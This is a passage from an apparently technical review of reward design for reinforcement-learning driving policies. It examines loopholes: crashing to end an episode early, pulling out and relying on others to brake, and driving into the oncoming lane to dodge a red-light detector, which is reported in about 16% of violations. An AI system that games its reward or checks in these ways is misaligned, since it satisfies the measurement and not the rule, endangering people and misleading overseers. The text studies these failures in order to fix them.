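Here "crash" is 1 if the car has just collided and 0 otherwise. After a collision, the last term is zero, so the target is just the reward for that step. This lowers the estimate if the car's expected future rewards were positive in total, and raises it if they were negative.

Whether a blocked car could gain by crashing depends on the time limit. Under the reward of Isele and colleagues, a car loses 1 by waiting out the full 20 seconds and 10 by colliding, so a blocked car would do better to wait. Under the reward of Chen and colleagues, a parked car loses 50 over an episode and a car that collides loses 10, so a car with no way forward would lose less by crashing at once, if the crash ended its episode.

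For driving, this remains a prediction. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a possible example with a robot arm that had to reach a target between pillars. The arm lost reward at every step for its distance from the target and for the time it took. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, a policy without the paper's added safety term deteriorated to a collision rate of 100%. Crashing would have prevented further losses, but other training failures could produce the same result.

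The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars and deducted 0.2 for each step inside one. This removed any gain from ending the episode early, but it allowed the arm to reach its target by going straight through a pillar. The alternative is to penalize a crashed car by the total of the per-step penalties it would have received until the time limit. Early in training, most cars in GPUDrive crash or leave the road within a second, so nearly all of them would receive almost the full penalty, and the value function would predict even lower returns.

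### Leaving the other driver to brake

A driver that causes danger receives no collision penalty if someone else prevents the crash. For example, a careful Tartu driver (C = 1) might save two seconds, adding about 0.1 to its return, by pulling out in front of a car. A crash at 10 m/s would reduce its return by 2.0, plus another 1.0 if it had four waypoints left. Pulling out therefore has the higher expected return if the other driver brakes in time in more than about 97% of cases. Copies of a careful policy could easily be that reliable.

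The other driver may even lose reward because of the manoeuvre. Tartu's comfort term deducts up to 0.01 for each step in which a car accelerates or brakes harder than 3 m/s². A driver that has to stop from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² brakes for 25 steps and loses up to 0.25, the value of a waypoint, while the driver that pulled out loses nothing.

The Tartu policy behaves as if other drivers will make room. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, and in 14% of them the car drove on and created a dangerous situation. The training reward did not penalize ignoring a stop sign. Of the better model's 15 collisions with vehicles, two happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop, and three happened in the oncoming lane while it was passing another vehicle. The recordings can't show whether the policy learned to rely on other drivers because their braking kept it from being penalized.

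One fix is to penalize close approaches as well as contact, as Nakka and colleagues do when the gap falls below half a metre. Cars may then stay so far apart that they can't merge or pass in dense traffic. Penalizing only the car that forced another to brake would avoid this, but it needs a rule for deciding who forced whom, and drivers could exploit that rule. Another fix is to train the policy among some vehicles that never brake for others. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, these are the tenth of the traffic that follows recorded paths. If such vehicles are common enough and the policy can't recognise them in time, it may learn to wait for everyone.

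### Satisfying the detector but not the rule

The clearest loophole in the Tartu study involves red lights rather than collisions. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses reward if it touches the line while the line is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that in about 16% of them (roughly 18), the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven around the line.

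The size of the rewards helps explain this. A driver with the highest weights loses 1 for crossing the red line, and waiting ten seconds delays about two waypoints, worth 0.5 in total. Driving against the direction of a lane loses up to 0.025 per step, so a one-second detour loses at most 0.25. The detour therefore loses less than waiting whenever the wait would be longer than about five seconds.

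Sisask and colleagues attribute the other 84% of violations to a difference between two rules. In training, a car gets no penalty if it has cleared the line before the light turns red. CARLA counts a violation if the car is not fully in the junction when the light turns red. The policy was following the rule it had trained on, so these cases aren't gaming. Someone has to look at the recordings to tell whether a violation comes from a loophole or from a mismatch between rules, because the violation count includes both.

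A policy won't necessarily use a loophole. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in almost the same way, yet its policy ran very few red lights.

They propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This would close the gap in the oncoming lane, but it could also penalize a car that entered on green and was still turning when the light changed. In their simulator, each light changes at random intervals of half a second to ten seconds. A car at 10 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so it often couldn't avoid the penalty and might learn to hesitate at green lights. The penalty would have to depend on the colour of the light when each car entered.

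The best-documented case involving collision penalties is the Gran Turismo agent. It got around every handwritten rule for assigning fault until its designers added a small penalty for any contact, which risked making it timid again.

A detector that registers only contact leaves another loophole, because a car that passes a pedestrian at 20 m/s with a centimetre to spare receives no penalty. Exploitation of this loophole has so far only been predicted. Enlarging every object's outline would penalize such passes, but an outline that is too large can block a usable road. If parked cars appear 10 cm larger on every side, a car driving between two of them needs at least 20 cm more room. In an extreme example from CARLA, the boxes that represent light poles extend over the lane. Sisask and colleagues left the poles out of the policy's observations, and the policy occasionally collided with them.

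In their 2021 review, Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published rewards for driving. They suggest that designers had probably noticed the worst ones while adjusting rewards by trial and error. But they suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward than while adjusting it. Designers could therefore miss a loophole that a policy starts to exploit only late in training.
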